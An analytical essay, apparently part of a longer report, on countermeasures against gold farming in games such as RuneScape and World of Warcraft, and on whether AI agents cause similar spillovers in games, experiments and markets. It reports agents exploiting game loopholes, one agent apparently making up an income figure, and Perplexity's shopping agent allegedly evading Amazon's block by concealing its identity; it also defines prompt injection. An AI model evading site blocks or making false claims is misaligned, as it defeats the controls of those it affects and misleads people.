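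By a rough calculation, Bonds appear to have replaced only part of the missing trade. In the first week, players redeemed over 800 years of membership and 3 million RuneCoins, a currency for Jagex's in-game store, which comes to about 40,000 Bonds. A player who reposted Jacmob's blog on a consumer forum said that Bonds were selling for 6 to 6.6 million coins each. At that price, the redeemed Bonds would be worth about 250 billion coins. Farmers had been selling about 1,190 billion coins a week, so a 63 per cent drop would be about 750 billion. The redeemed Bonds could account for about a third of that drop, though some players may have bought Bonds with coins and not yet redeemed them.

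It is unclear how long the reduction lasted. A month after the launch, Rose reported Jagex's claim of an 81 per cent reduction in a single month, but the company had given the same figure after a week. MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* also cites a cut of over 80 per cent. If both articles repeated the first week's result, they add no evidence about later weeks. In *Permanent F2P Discussion*, which proposed Bonds for Old School RuneScape, Jagex said Bonds had reduced real-world trading and botting in the main game.

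Farms were still selling gold in Old School RuneScape years after the game got Bonds. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) found that illicit sellers charged an average of 49.5 cents per million coins. The study gives the official price as $1.45 in one place and $4.17 in another. Even at the lower figure, the illicit price was about a third of the official one.

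Jagex argued in 2013 that Bonds didn't need to match the farms' prices. This is partly right, because farms lose the cautious buyers who will pay three times as much for a Bond. But other buyers will take a risk to save money, and farms that can profit at 50 cents per million coins will keep selling to them.

EVE Online also shows that official sales don't remove the need for bans. CCP introduced PLEX in 2008, but in June 2009 it still banned about 2 per cent of active accounts for farming. The mass ban came so soon after PLEX that their effects would be hard to separate, even with a complete record of illicit ISK prices.

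Blizzard used the WoW Token in its main game for years before adding it to the Western servers of World of Warcraft Classic, which recreates earlier versions of the game. In the first version recreated, players had to save for a horse or choose which skills they could afford, so buying gold would have removed much of the challenge. Blizzard allowed the Token in a later version, Wrath of the Lich King. In a statement reproduced by Wowhead, it argued that players of that version already earned enough through ordinary play for potions and other necessities, so few would feel they had to buy a Token.

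The statement gives no figures on illicit sales in the main game before and after the Token, which would have been the most useful evidence for adding it elsewhere. Blizzard described the Token as one tool among many and said it could not lower players' demand for gold. In the previous two weeks, the company had closed 73,057 World of Warcraft accounts for exploitative behaviour.

Blizzard's own sales give it an added reason to catch farms, and some players suspect that it bans gold sellers to protect those sales. In *Buying Gold from Third Parties is Forbidden*, a discussion on the company's forum, one player complained that third parties offered better value and that Blizzard could only threaten the sellers' customers.

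Players can also use one game's official currency sales to get gold in a game that has none. According to Jagex, a quarter of Old School RuneScape's players had used Bonds this way before the game had its own. They would buy a Bond, sell it for gold in the main game and swap that gold with other players for Old School gold. Blizzard used to warn players that such swaps were risky, and has since prohibited them between Classic servers and between versions of World of Warcraft, as Icy Veins' *Gold Swapping/Trading in Classic and Between Classic and Retail Now Prohibited* reports. Blizzard said that the swaps were often linked to gold selling.

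In Diablo III, Blizzard went further and let players sell equipment to each other for real money in an auction house that opened in 2012. Sellers could take cash instead of game time or store credit, so anyone running a bot had a lawful market for whatever it found. Blizzard closed the auction house in March 2014 because buying equipment undermined the game's main activity, killing monsters to find it. It closed the separate auction house for in-game gold at the same time, so it objected to easy trade and not only to sales for real money. The closure doesn't show whether official sales had reduced illicit ones.

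### The Old School RuneScape tax and item sink

On 9 December 2021, Jagex introduced a 1 per cent tax on Grand Exchange sales. The proceeds fund an item sink, which buys and deletes expensive items. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues estimated the effects of both, using daily prices and volumes for about 4,000 goods from August 2021 to August 2022. The data were collected through RuneLite, a program that roughly three quarters of players used to run the game.

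Other changes in December could have distorted a simple before-and-after comparison, so the researchers compared goods just below and just above the price at which the tax began to apply. Goods that sold for less than 100 coins were exempt, and the comparison covered goods priced from 80 to 120 coins. If the tax discouraged trade, volume should drop suddenly at 100 coins, but they detected no drop.

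The 1 per cent tax was also capped at 5 million coins, so it stopped rising once the price reached 500 million. The researchers therefore looked for a change in the slope of trading volume at that price. They estimated that the tax reduced volume there by 6.9 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 13 per cent.

These results suggest that a small tax does little to discourage trade, but they apply only to goods near the two thresholds. The method also assumes that goods on either side of a threshold are otherwise alike, which would be false at 100 coins if many sellers cut their prices to 99 to avoid the tax.

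The researchers evaluated the item sink with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where S₀ and S₁ are the average prices of the items in the sink before and after it began, and C₀ and C₁ are the same averages for a comparison group. The study used the logarithms of prices, so the differences are approximately percentage changes.

Jagex began buying 34 items on 9 December and another 27 a week later. The study compared them with other items that cost more than 100,000 coins on average and whose prices had almost no correlation with those of any item in the sink. In the first round, prices rose by about 5 per cent in the comparison group and 12 per cent in the sink group, so the estimated effect was 7 per cent (range 5.0 to 9.6). The estimated effect in the second round was 14.4 per cent (11.9 to 16.9), although the standard error printed in the study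 implies a wider range of about 10 to 19. The sink had no detectable effect on the number of items traded in either round.

The comparison group is a doubtful guide to what would have happened to the sink items without the policy, because the prices of the two groups normally move independently. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues chose it to avoid items that the sink might affect indirectly, as it could if players who could no longer afford one sword bought another. They did check that the two groups had similar trends before December. The price rises are also what one would expect when a new buyer enters the market, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

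The researchers tracked the prices several popular sellers charged for illicit gold. Prices stayed between about 40 and 60 cents per million coins, and neither their average nor their variability changed significantly when the tax and sink began. The researchers concluded that the measures had not meaningfully affected real-world trading.

The tax was too small to make this a strong test. If farms had passed its full cost on to buyers, the average price would have risen from 49.5 to 50 cents, which would be hard to notice within that range. Farms that collected coins directly from monsters paid no tax on them. The study also had no data on how much gold was sold, so it could have missed a drop in sales while the price held steady.

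In Shokrizade's example, a bot makes $5 in sales an hour and keeps $2.50 after costs. A 1 per cent tax on everything it sells reduces that profit to $2.45. The 2 per cent rate that Jagex adopted later would leave $2.40. Only a 50 per cent rate would eliminate the profit, and ordinary players would have to pay it too. The item sink may slightly help some farms, because bots that collect the items Jagex buys can sell them for more.

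### The Economy Hold and the dungeon exploit

A more recent measure lets an operator block gold deliveries to or from suspected accounts without restricting everyone. On 14 October 2026, Blizzard announced a "Temporary Economy Hold" for *World of Warcraft: Forever*, which was still in public testing. According to GamesRadar+, the hold restricts a suspected account's use of trade, mail, guild banks and the auction house while staff investigate whether it sold or received illicit gold. Blizzard wants to stop the gold before it reaches a buyer or enters the wider economy. People were already buying gold in the test version, even though Blizzard would erase everyone's progress before the full release.

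Blizzard said that people playing normally were unlikely to face a hold, but warned that there "may be false positives" while it adjusted the system. A mistaken hold should do less harm than a mistaken ban, because the player keeps the account and can still fight monsters. But without the auction house, they may be unable to buy potions for that evening's battle or sell what they gathered.

The hold also gives staff time to look for a second sign of botting. In the earlier example, one test wrongly flagged 39,200 people, and a second, independent test cleared all but 1,568. If Blizzard held every flagged account for three days while it ran the second test, the wrongly flagged players would lose a total of 117,600 days of trading, but nearly all of them would avoid a ban.

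Farms will probably respond by moving gold more often. If each bot passes its gold on every hour, a hold on one bot traps at most an hour's output. A hold on the banker account that collects from a hundred bots would trap far more, so the measure depends on finding the accounts where gold accumulates before they deliver it.

Blizzard used similar locks in November, after players found a way to collect valuable loot repeatedly in a dungeon called Blackmaw Hold. Some were making more than 100 gold an hour. GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard swings ban hammer at World of Warcraft* reports that a couple of hundred players exploited the fault. Blizzard fixed it, locked their accounts, began removing the gold and took further action against the worst offenders. Out of Games' *WoW Forever Economy Update* calls the restrictions "economy locks".

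Taking back the gold removes the reward for exploiting a fault, but only if the operator acts before players spend it. Suppose a player makes 1,000 gold by selling the loot to shops, then pays another player 600 for a sword. Blizzard can take the remaining 400 gold and the sword, but the other 600 now belongs to the seller, who dealt honestly. Taking it would be unfair, but leaving it would keep some of the new money in circulation. A quick lock prevents much of this problem.

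Blizzard also has to decide what counts as abuse. It said it would act against "intentional abuse", but acknowledged that finding efficient places to earn gold has always been part of the game. If one dungeon pays ten times as much as any other, a player may simply feel lucky after two visits, but may know that something is wrong if they keep repeating it.

### Jagex's rule on market manipulation

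Jagex relied even more on intent in September 2026, when it responded to the traders who hoarded Robin Hood hats to promote a meme coin. Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Code of Conduct* quotes Jagex's definition of real-world trading, which concerned buying or selling "in the real world". The traders did not need to buy or sell the hats that way, but Jagex still called the scheme real-world trading because it gave people a financial reason to influence the game's economy.

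According to GamesRadar+, Jagex alone decides whether an activity is malicious manipulation. It may also punish players for unintended effects on the economy, and it bases the penalty on their "suspected intent".

Suppose two players each buy 200 hats. One expects the hats' in-game price to rise, and the other wants to attract buyers to a meme coin. Jagex's logs show the same purchases for both, so it has to look elsewhere for evidence of motive, such as posts promoting the coin. If it can't connect those posts to an account, it has to guess why the player bought the hats.

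A broad rule lets Jagex respond to schemes that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of forbidden trades can't do. But under such a rule, honest speculators can't tell in advance how many hats they may safely buy. The Grand Exchange already has a clearer rule that limits how many of each item a player can buy in four hours. Jagex could tighten that limit for rare items, though traders with many accounts would get around it more easily than a collector with one account. A sensible compromise would be for Jagex to publish numerical limits for ordinary trading and require evidence of a link to outside money before imposing the heaviest penalties.

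### How to compare the measures

None of these operators has been able to stop banning accounts after adopting trade rules or official sales. An operator therefore needs to find out which measure adds most to its bans, and at what cost to ordinary players. The price of illicit gold can't answer this alone, because measures that reduce the trade can move the price in opposite directions:

| What the measure acts on | Examples | Price of illicit gold | Amount sold |
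|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Bans on bots, taxes on farmed goods, removal of exploited gold | Rises | Falls |
| Demand | Official sales, penalties for buyers | Falls | Falls |
| Transfer | Trade limits, Economy Hold | Rises for buyers, but farms keep less after delivery costs | Falls |

Jagex's market-manipulation rule is aimed at people who profit from moving prices, so sales of illicit gold would be a poor test of it.

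World of Warcraft would suit an experiment because many of its servers have had separate economies. Blizzard could continue its usual bans on 40 similar servers, then randomly choose ten to add official sales, ten to add a trade limit and ten to add the Economy Hold. On each server, it would use trade logs and test purchases from sellers to estimate how much illicit gold reached buyers. It would also record how many ordinary players left and how many innocent people lost access to trade. The experiment should run for at least 18 months, since farms take time to adapt.

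Suppose sellers delivered 100 million gold a month on the servers with bans alone, 60 million on those with official sales and 20 million on those with a trade limit. Suppose also that official sales drove away 1 per cent of players and the trade limit 8 per cent. The trade limit would stop twice as much gold as official sales, but official sales would stop four times as much for each player lost. Blizzard would have to decide whether stopping another 40 million gold a month was worth losing another 7 per cent of its players.

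Jagex's general trade limit probably obstructed farms more than anything else it tried, but players disliked it so much that Jagex withdrew it. Bonds did not restrict ordinary trade and may have reduced illicit sales substantially, at least at first. On this evidence, the best additions to bans are strict transfer limits on new accounts and, where gold is already plentiful, official sales, because neither takes much away from established players.

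## Whether AI agents cause the same spillovers

The bots that Jagex, CCP Games and NCSoft banned mostly followed scripts. AI agents are more adaptable, so they might cause less trouble, or they might find more ways to cause it. The closest comparison is with games whose developers have invited AI agents to play.

### Games built for AI agents

*RS-SDK* is a free research kit that lets AI agents play a copy of RuneScape as it was in 2004, on servers unconnected with Jagex. The agent writes short TypeScript programs, runs them, reads what happened in the game and corrects the code. The kit's developers ask people not to play by hand on the demonstration server, and have switched off the random events that once interrupted bots. They also turned chat off by default to protect agents from scams and from "prompt injection", which is text with hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent.

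*RuneBench*, a set of tests built on the kit, measures how quickly agents train their characters' skills. At first its developer scored the total experience an agent gained in a fixed time. The winners often found one simple routine and repeated it with as few stops as possible, which is also how a gold-farming script works. The developer then switched to scoring an agent's fastest experience gain over any 15 seconds, to reward agents for seeking better methods. RuneBench doesn't yet test agents that play together, so it has no data on prices or on how much ore one agent leaves for the next.

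SpaceMolt, an online space game that opened in early 2026, has a shared economy. Its characters are AI agents or simpler programs, and their human owners give orders and watch. An owner connects a model such as Claude or ChatGPT to the game, which updates every ten seconds, and the agent mines, hauls, builds and trades. The night before the game opened to the public, its creator, Langworth, noted in a post titled *SpaceMolt* that agents don't get tired and wondered whether they would mine forever. Some owners send their agent the same prompt over and over so that it never stops.

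The developers opened an exchange on 13 February. Six days later, the game had 2,304 accounts and 179.9 million credits, its currency, according to SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026). SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026) reported 4,735 accounts and 1.1 billion credits by 13 April. Credits per account thus rose from about 78,000 to about 232,000 in less than eight weeks. The starting figure is uncertain, because SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026), posted only a day before the first count, put total credits at 28.8 million.

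It's less clear what happened to prices. The developers called the economy inflationary in February. In March, SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) reported that inflation among components had swung by 231 points in six hours. In April, weapon makers oversupplied the exchange. The developers calculate a weekly price index from completed trades, according to SpaceMolt's *Taxes & the Economy*, but keep it for internal use. Some early distortions also had nothing to do with AI agents. The simple programs that manage space stations had tied up 80 per cent of the stations' assets in orders for goods that no player could yet make.

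The evidence of crowding is clearer. One owner ran a fleet of more than 100 mining and trading bots called Kurarin. Dozens of them blew themselves up to collect the free equipment that came with new ships, and when the developers closed that loophole, the owner had the bots kill one another for combat experience. The fleet made up perhaps a tenth of the accounts online, but when it left, the number of events in the game fell by 56 per cent overnight.

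Another owner, Brocktree, sent out about 160 miners and 40 haulers on a normal day. Everything they collected passed through one character that never left its station, much as a gold farm's hunters deliver to a banker. SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026) reports that Brocktree was using roughly half of the month's server bandwidth. The cost was probably small, since hosting the whole game cost about 330 dollars a month in the spring. Brocktree is also one of the donors who pay for it. The developers did not report whether either fleet left other miners short of ore. Groups of agents had strip-mined asteroid belts in the first weeks, but a galaxy of about 500 star systems may have had plenty of ore left.

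The best price data come from August, when an attack wrecked a station belonging to a faction called Ironlight Combine. Over the next 23 hours, the faction spent 24.8 million credits on the exchange, about seven times its recent rate. SpaceMolt's *AetherWraith Wrecked a Station. Then the Economy Moved* (2026) separates what Ironlight paid from what everybody else paid, since a large buyer can raise the average price without affecting anyone else. If Ironlight buys 300 steel plates at 30 credits each and other players buy 100 at 10, the average is 25, but the others still pay 10.

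Steel roughly followed that pattern. Its average price more than doubled, while other buyers paid about the same as before. Aluminium ore more than doubled in price for other buyers too, a pecuniary externality that moved money from them to the miners. Across 126 actively traded items, other buyers' prices were generally flat or lower, so the spending spree did not cause general inflation.

All these figures come from the game's developers, who used Claude to write the March and April posts and warned that they couldn't verify every anecdote. The figures also don't separate AI agents from ordinary scripts. SpaceMolt shows that automated fleets can crowd a server and move prices in a game built for them, but it has no human players, so it can't show whether the fleets would make a game less enjoyable for people.

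### Agents that share a server or a fishery

Laboratory experiments can isolate the agents' own choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and let them choose between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so a well-coordinated group could finish in two rounds.

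In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna controlled every agent, and the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents chose server A, which processed six jobs. The ten rejected agents all moved to server B, which processed two, and the remaining eight went back to A. The last two jobs finished in the fourth round. All 12 groups did exactly this. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

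The main experiment added a failure. Server A broke down and recovered, but the status report that the agents read was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. In one version, the researchers brought nine agents to the last round with unfinished jobs and showed them a record of a successful request at A. The number of jobs completed in that round is

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

where m is the number of agents that choose A and b is the number that choose B. Seven at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A in all 24 groups that had received a description of how A might recover. Six jobs finished and B stood idle. An agent that expected the others to choose A had a two-in-three chance there and a certain place at B.

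The shared record still helped overall, cutting missed deadlines in these groups from 29.7 to 18.8 per cent. But all five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused. Bots crowd games because they work fast and never log off, whereas these agents had one modest job each and collided because they responded to the same information in the same way. When the researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, without saying what it was for, agents running on two of the models spread out and completed more jobs. The experiment had no human groups, so it can't show whether people would have shared the servers better.

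Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, found similar collisions in a task where two agents had to collect eight balls and got nothing if both reached for the same one. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help. With the models' randomness turned off, no pair finished. They then had each agent work out a division of labour from the scene and take the share that matched its role. The success rate across all their tests was 99.6 per cent with this method, compared with 71.1 per cent when agents tried to predict each other.

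They also tried the method in GovSim, a simulation in which agents repeatedly harvest a shared resource, such as a fishery, and can destroy it by taking too much. The group's total gain rose from 207 to 400. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models in the original GovSim tests sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. Those tests used models from 2024, and the later gain shows how much the result depends on an agent's instructions.

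Agents may still refuse rules that would save a resource. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a fishery by writing harvest rules as short programs and voting on them. In the harshest setting, the fishery could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove some of them from the group, but almost always voted those laws down.

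Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that whether smarter agents share a resource better depends on how scarce it is. Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Groups with varied models and the ability to learn overloaded it more often than the simplest group did when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more than half.

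The title overstates what this experiment can show. Agents in the simplest group made their decisions without a language model. Each tried to use the resource with a fixed probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, such as two in seven when seven agents shared a resource that could serve two, so their average demand matched capacity by design. The other groups used GPT-2 and similarly small, old models, and separate code did the learning. Johnson also cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse than smaller ones, but all of those models are now out of date too.

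### Agents that shop

A market adds sellers who want the agents' attention. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated one at Microsoft, with up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an order. The researchers scored each purchase as

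U = V × F − P

where U is the customer's gain, V is the value of getting what they asked for, F is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it didn't, and P is the price. A customer who values a meal at 24 dollars and pays 11 gains 13 dollars if it is right and loses 11 if it isn't.

When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When an ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product.

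Part of this loss resembles the harm from gold sellers' advertisements. Bansal and colleagues suspected that conversations with unsuitable businesses filled up an agent's working text and brought in poor offers early. A business that replies to everyone at once spends almost nothing on the extra messages, but they harm customers and better but slower businesses. The experiment didn't test whether businesses would flood the market on purpose, because businesses could only answer customers who had contacted them. All the models are also more than a year old. In one example from SpaceMolt, an agent recruited for its faction by promising an income of 314,000 credits an hour, a figure the developers believed it had made up.

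Agents could also harm buyers by keeping prices high, which gold farms seldom did because they undercut one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language-model agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Most of the extra price is a transfer from buyers to sellers. But a customer who would have paid 12 dollars won't buy at 14, and no seller gains the benefit that customer loses.

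### Crawlers and software maintainers

Cheap automation already creates work for other people outside games and laboratories. A web crawler, for example, is a program that downloads pages automatically for purposes such as building a search index or collecting text to train AI models. The site's owner pays to send each page whether or not a person reads it. Many sites store ready-made copies of popular pages, which cost little to send. But a crawler that goes through a whole site also requests obscure pages, which the server has to build from scratch.

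Axios' *The bot population bomb* reported in February 2026 that bots' share of web traffic had grown rapidly in 2025, but gave no figure. Even an exact share of traffic could greatly understate bots' share of the cost. If people make a million requests to a site at 0.01 cents each and crawlers make 200,000 at 0.1 cents each, the crawlers account for a sixth of the requests but $200 of the site's $300 cost. "Bots" also includes ordinary search engines, which send visitors to the sites they read.

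The maintainers of widely used software face a different burden. They check reports of security flaws, repair the code and release new versions, often as volunteers. AI has made flaws much easier to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI had found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed.

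If each outstanding report took two hours to check, maintainers would need more than 9,700 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person, before they repaired anything. That is a burden on people who didn't ask for the search. But the search also has a benefit, because the flaws existed before the AI found them and fixing them makes everyone who uses the software safer. The 4 per cent may also improve as maintainers work through recent reports. A better measure of the burden would compare how long other urgent repairs wait in these projects with how long they wait in similar projects that received no AI-found reports.

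### Where the comparison with game bots breaks down

Game operators usually forbid gold-farming bots, while many AI agents act for customers that businesses want. A hotel gains a guest when it takes a booking from an agent, so it would be foolish to ban every automated visitor. But a welcome agent can still interfere with others. Every agent in the server experiment had a legitimate job, and SpaceMolt's developers had invited owners like Brocktree to play.

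Agents also help people and programs they have no duty to serve. When ships in SpaceMolt ran out of fuel, the developers set up paid rescue missions. Agents flew out, dropped off some fuel and left without collecting the reward. One faction's numbered rescue requests have since reached the 1,500s. The stranded pilots paid nothing for this help, whereas buyers pay for the farmed ore they benefit from. Any count of spillovers from AI agents should therefore include benefits as well as costs, and check whether the same people receive both. For example, reports that make a program safer can also take up all of its maintainer's weekends.

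Unlike a script, an agent can read a notice and act on it. In one version of the server experiment, GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9 per cent of deadlines. After the researchers added 69 words on how server A might recover, it missed 6.8 per cent. A reminder of rules the agents already had only reduced the figure to 51.6 per cent. But the 69 words helped the agents do their own jobs, so this is weak evidence that they would obey a rule that left their principals worse off. An owner can also tell an agent to look for loopholes, as Kurarin's owner did with bots. Some owners don't trust instructions alone. SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void* describes one who hid the self-destruct command from his agents after one of them blew up a new cargo ship.

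Most game bots repeat one task, so they concentrate on the same herbs or monsters. General-purpose agents might use a wider range of resources because their users want different things, but only if the agents also choose differently. In the game SpaceMolt, the developers used a Claude model to write a quest about a mysterious signal, and another Claude playing the game independently founded a cult with a very similar story. If thousands of people ask the same model for a quiet, inexpensive hotel in Lisbon, the agents may all try to book the same one.

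Inflation is the spillover from game bots that AI agents are least likely to cause. A bot that kills monsters creates new coins, but an AI agent in an ordinary market can only spend money that already exists. The closest equivalent to new coins is a company's giveaway, such as free credit for opening an account. An agent that opens a thousand accounts would drain the company's budget without raising prices across the economy.

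The computing cost of each decision limits AI agents less than it once seemed to, because an agent can write a bot, pay for the model's work once and leave the program running all night. Brocktree said that "scripts are cheaper than tokens", the units of text by which companies charge for language models. His models help write the scripts, and the scripts do the mining. *RS-SDK* works in much the same way. Brocktree did the planning himself because agents had failed whenever he gave it to them. Later in 2026, one of SpaceMolt's developers had a single session of Claude Opus 5.5 build and run a fleet of 154 ships. It wrote the code, flew every ship and reached eighth place in the game's wealth ranking.

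### Observed and predicted spillovers

The evidence is strongest for crowding and weakest for effects on people who don't use agents at all:

| Spillover | Evidence with AI agents | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Observed in experiments; SpaceMolt's fleets mix agents and scripts | Waiting times and server costs for everyone else |
| Price changes in particular goods | Observed in SpaceMolt | Prices that other buyers pay |
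| Inflation | Uncertain in SpaceMolt, unlikely elsewhere | A published index of completed trades |
| Unwanted messages | Predicted from the bias towards first offers | Messages that people and agents receive per purchase |
| Extra work for those who check results | Observed among software maintainers | Hours per report and delays to other work |
| Pressure on others to use agents | Predicted | Whether people adopt agents sooner where many others have them |

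To measure how AI agents harm people who don't use them, a researcher has to compare whole markets. Suppose a restaurant-booking service picks 40 similar cities and allows agents in 20 of them, chosen at random. In the cities without agents, 80 per cent of customers get the table they want. In the cities with agents, 90 per cent of customers who use one get the table they want, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else.

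Compared with customers in the cities without agents, agent users in the second group of cities gained 10 percentage points and everyone else lost 10. A comparison within the second group alone would suggest that an agent raises its user's success rate by 20 points, twice what users actually gained. If 40 per cent of customers use agents, the average success rate is 78 per cent, 2 points lower than in the cities without agents. Out of every 100 customers, six without agents miss a table they would otherwise have had, and only four with agents gain one. The other two tables might stand empty because agents booked several places and cancelled too late. The service should also vary the number of agents from city to city, because a few might do no harm on a quiet evening but a lot on a busy one.

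## Which methods carry over to deployed AI agents

The booking service in that example could run its experiment because it controls its own website, where it can admit agents in one city, refuse them in another, cancel bookings and close accounts. But if an agent also reserved tables for the same evening through two rival services, each service would see only one ordinary booking. A game operator can see everything a bot does in the game, because it all passes through the operator's own computers.

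### Who has the powers of a game operator

Operators rely on five powers when they fight bots. Outside games, different organisations hold parts of each:

| Game operator's power | Who has something similar over AI agents | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| One ledger of all money and goods | Banks and payment networks; marketplaces, for their own sales | Banks rarely know what the money bought, and marketplaces can't see sales elsewhere |
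| Full sight of behaviour | Websites see requests; model providers see instructions and output | Each has only half of the record |
| Reversing trades | Banks, payment networks and marketplaces | They can return money, but not a missed table or a volunteer's weekend |
| Control of the rules | Websites and model providers, for their own services; states, for everyone | Websites have no reach beyond their own pages, and states have no logs and act slowly |
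| One contract with every player | Websites, with account holders; model providers, with customers | A website often has no contract with the company that built the agent |

A model provider, the company that runs a language model for its customers, can see what a user told an agent to do but may never learn that a restaurant turned somebody away as a result. Some models run on the user's own computer, where no provider sees anything. A state could order these companies to share records or make one of them liable for the damage, but it would probably act long after a game operator would have changed the game's rules.

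Incentives differ too. Jagex loses subscriptions if bots drive players out of RuneScape, but a model provider loses nothing directly when its agent crowds a stranger's website. A method from games carries over only if someone has both the power to apply it and a reason to do so for other people's benefit.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep the Assistant, an optional shopping agent in the Comet web browser, out of its store. The AI startup Perplexity released Comet in 2025. Judge Smith (2026) explains how the Assistant works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's computer then requests the page from Amazon. Amazon sees only those requests,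 while Perplexity sees the screenshots and the task.

Browsers normally send each website a short line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies them. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, because Amazon could then have blocked it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string. The alleged exchange resembles the one between Blizzard's Warden and Glider.

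Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. The trial judge thought the question close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, an order barring the agent while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, which had also decided the Glider appeal, suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August.

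Smith reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable after its software kept sending messages through Facebook against Facebook's instructions. But the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

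The ruling does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, and new evidence about Perplexity's control of the Assistant could change the result. The court adds in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing and, according to MLex (2026), argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended consequences. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

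Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse and Meta had declined. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a popup saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Amazon Conditions of Use they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

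Blizzard ended up in a similar position after the Glider appeal, with a rule against bots that it could enforce as a contract. Such a contract most clearly binds the company's own customers, who may know little about how the agent behaves.

### What to detect when agents are welcome

Every detector that NCSOFT used on Aion or Lineage was meant to separate programs from people, which made sense because the rules banned programs. But a business that accepts agents gains little from knowing which customers use them.

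Suppose a restaurant booking service takes 100,000 reservations a month, 30,000 of them through agents. Some customers book more tables than they need and cancel the extras too late for anyone else to use them. Agents make 600 of these extra bookings and people make 200. A perfect detector of automation would flag all 30,000 agent bookings, of which only 2 per cent are extras, and miss the 200 extras booked by people. A simple search for customers who hold two tables at the same hour would find most of the extras in both groups, without the service having to guess whether an agent or a person made each booking.

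The service could go further and estimate what each customer's activity costs others:

E = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + nₖcₖ

where n₁ to nₖ count the customer's actions of each kind, and c₁ to cₖ are the costs that one such action imposes on other people. If an agent requests 2,000 pages at 0.1 cents each and cancels three tables late at a loss of 20 dollars each, E is 62 dollars, nearly all of it from the cancellations. A service that only limited the rate of page requests would leave most of the harm alone. The costs are hard to estimate, but even rough figures would help the service decide which behaviour to look for.

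Some of the best methods for detecting game bots would work less well on AI agents. A system like BotTRep, which looks for characters that move alike, might wrongly attribute thousands of unrelated people's agents to one owner because the agents run on the same language model and make the same choices, such as booking the same hotel.

Behavioural detection carries over to AI agents where whoever keeps the logs can also see the harm. Booking services, for example, can see late cancellations. Software maintainers can tell which reports of security flaws were false only after spending time checking them, so detection helps them much less unless the same sender keeps sending reports.

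### Tracing and holding money

NCSOFT's researchers could find gold farms in trade logs because the farms have to collect their gold somewhere. The same method should work for agents that buy things for a central owner. If 500 accounts each buy four concert tickets and transfer them to one reseller, a marketplace that handles both steps will see a star-shaped network with the reseller at its centre. If the resale takes place on another website, the marketplace will have no record of it. The bank sees money reach the reseller but may not know that it was for tickets.

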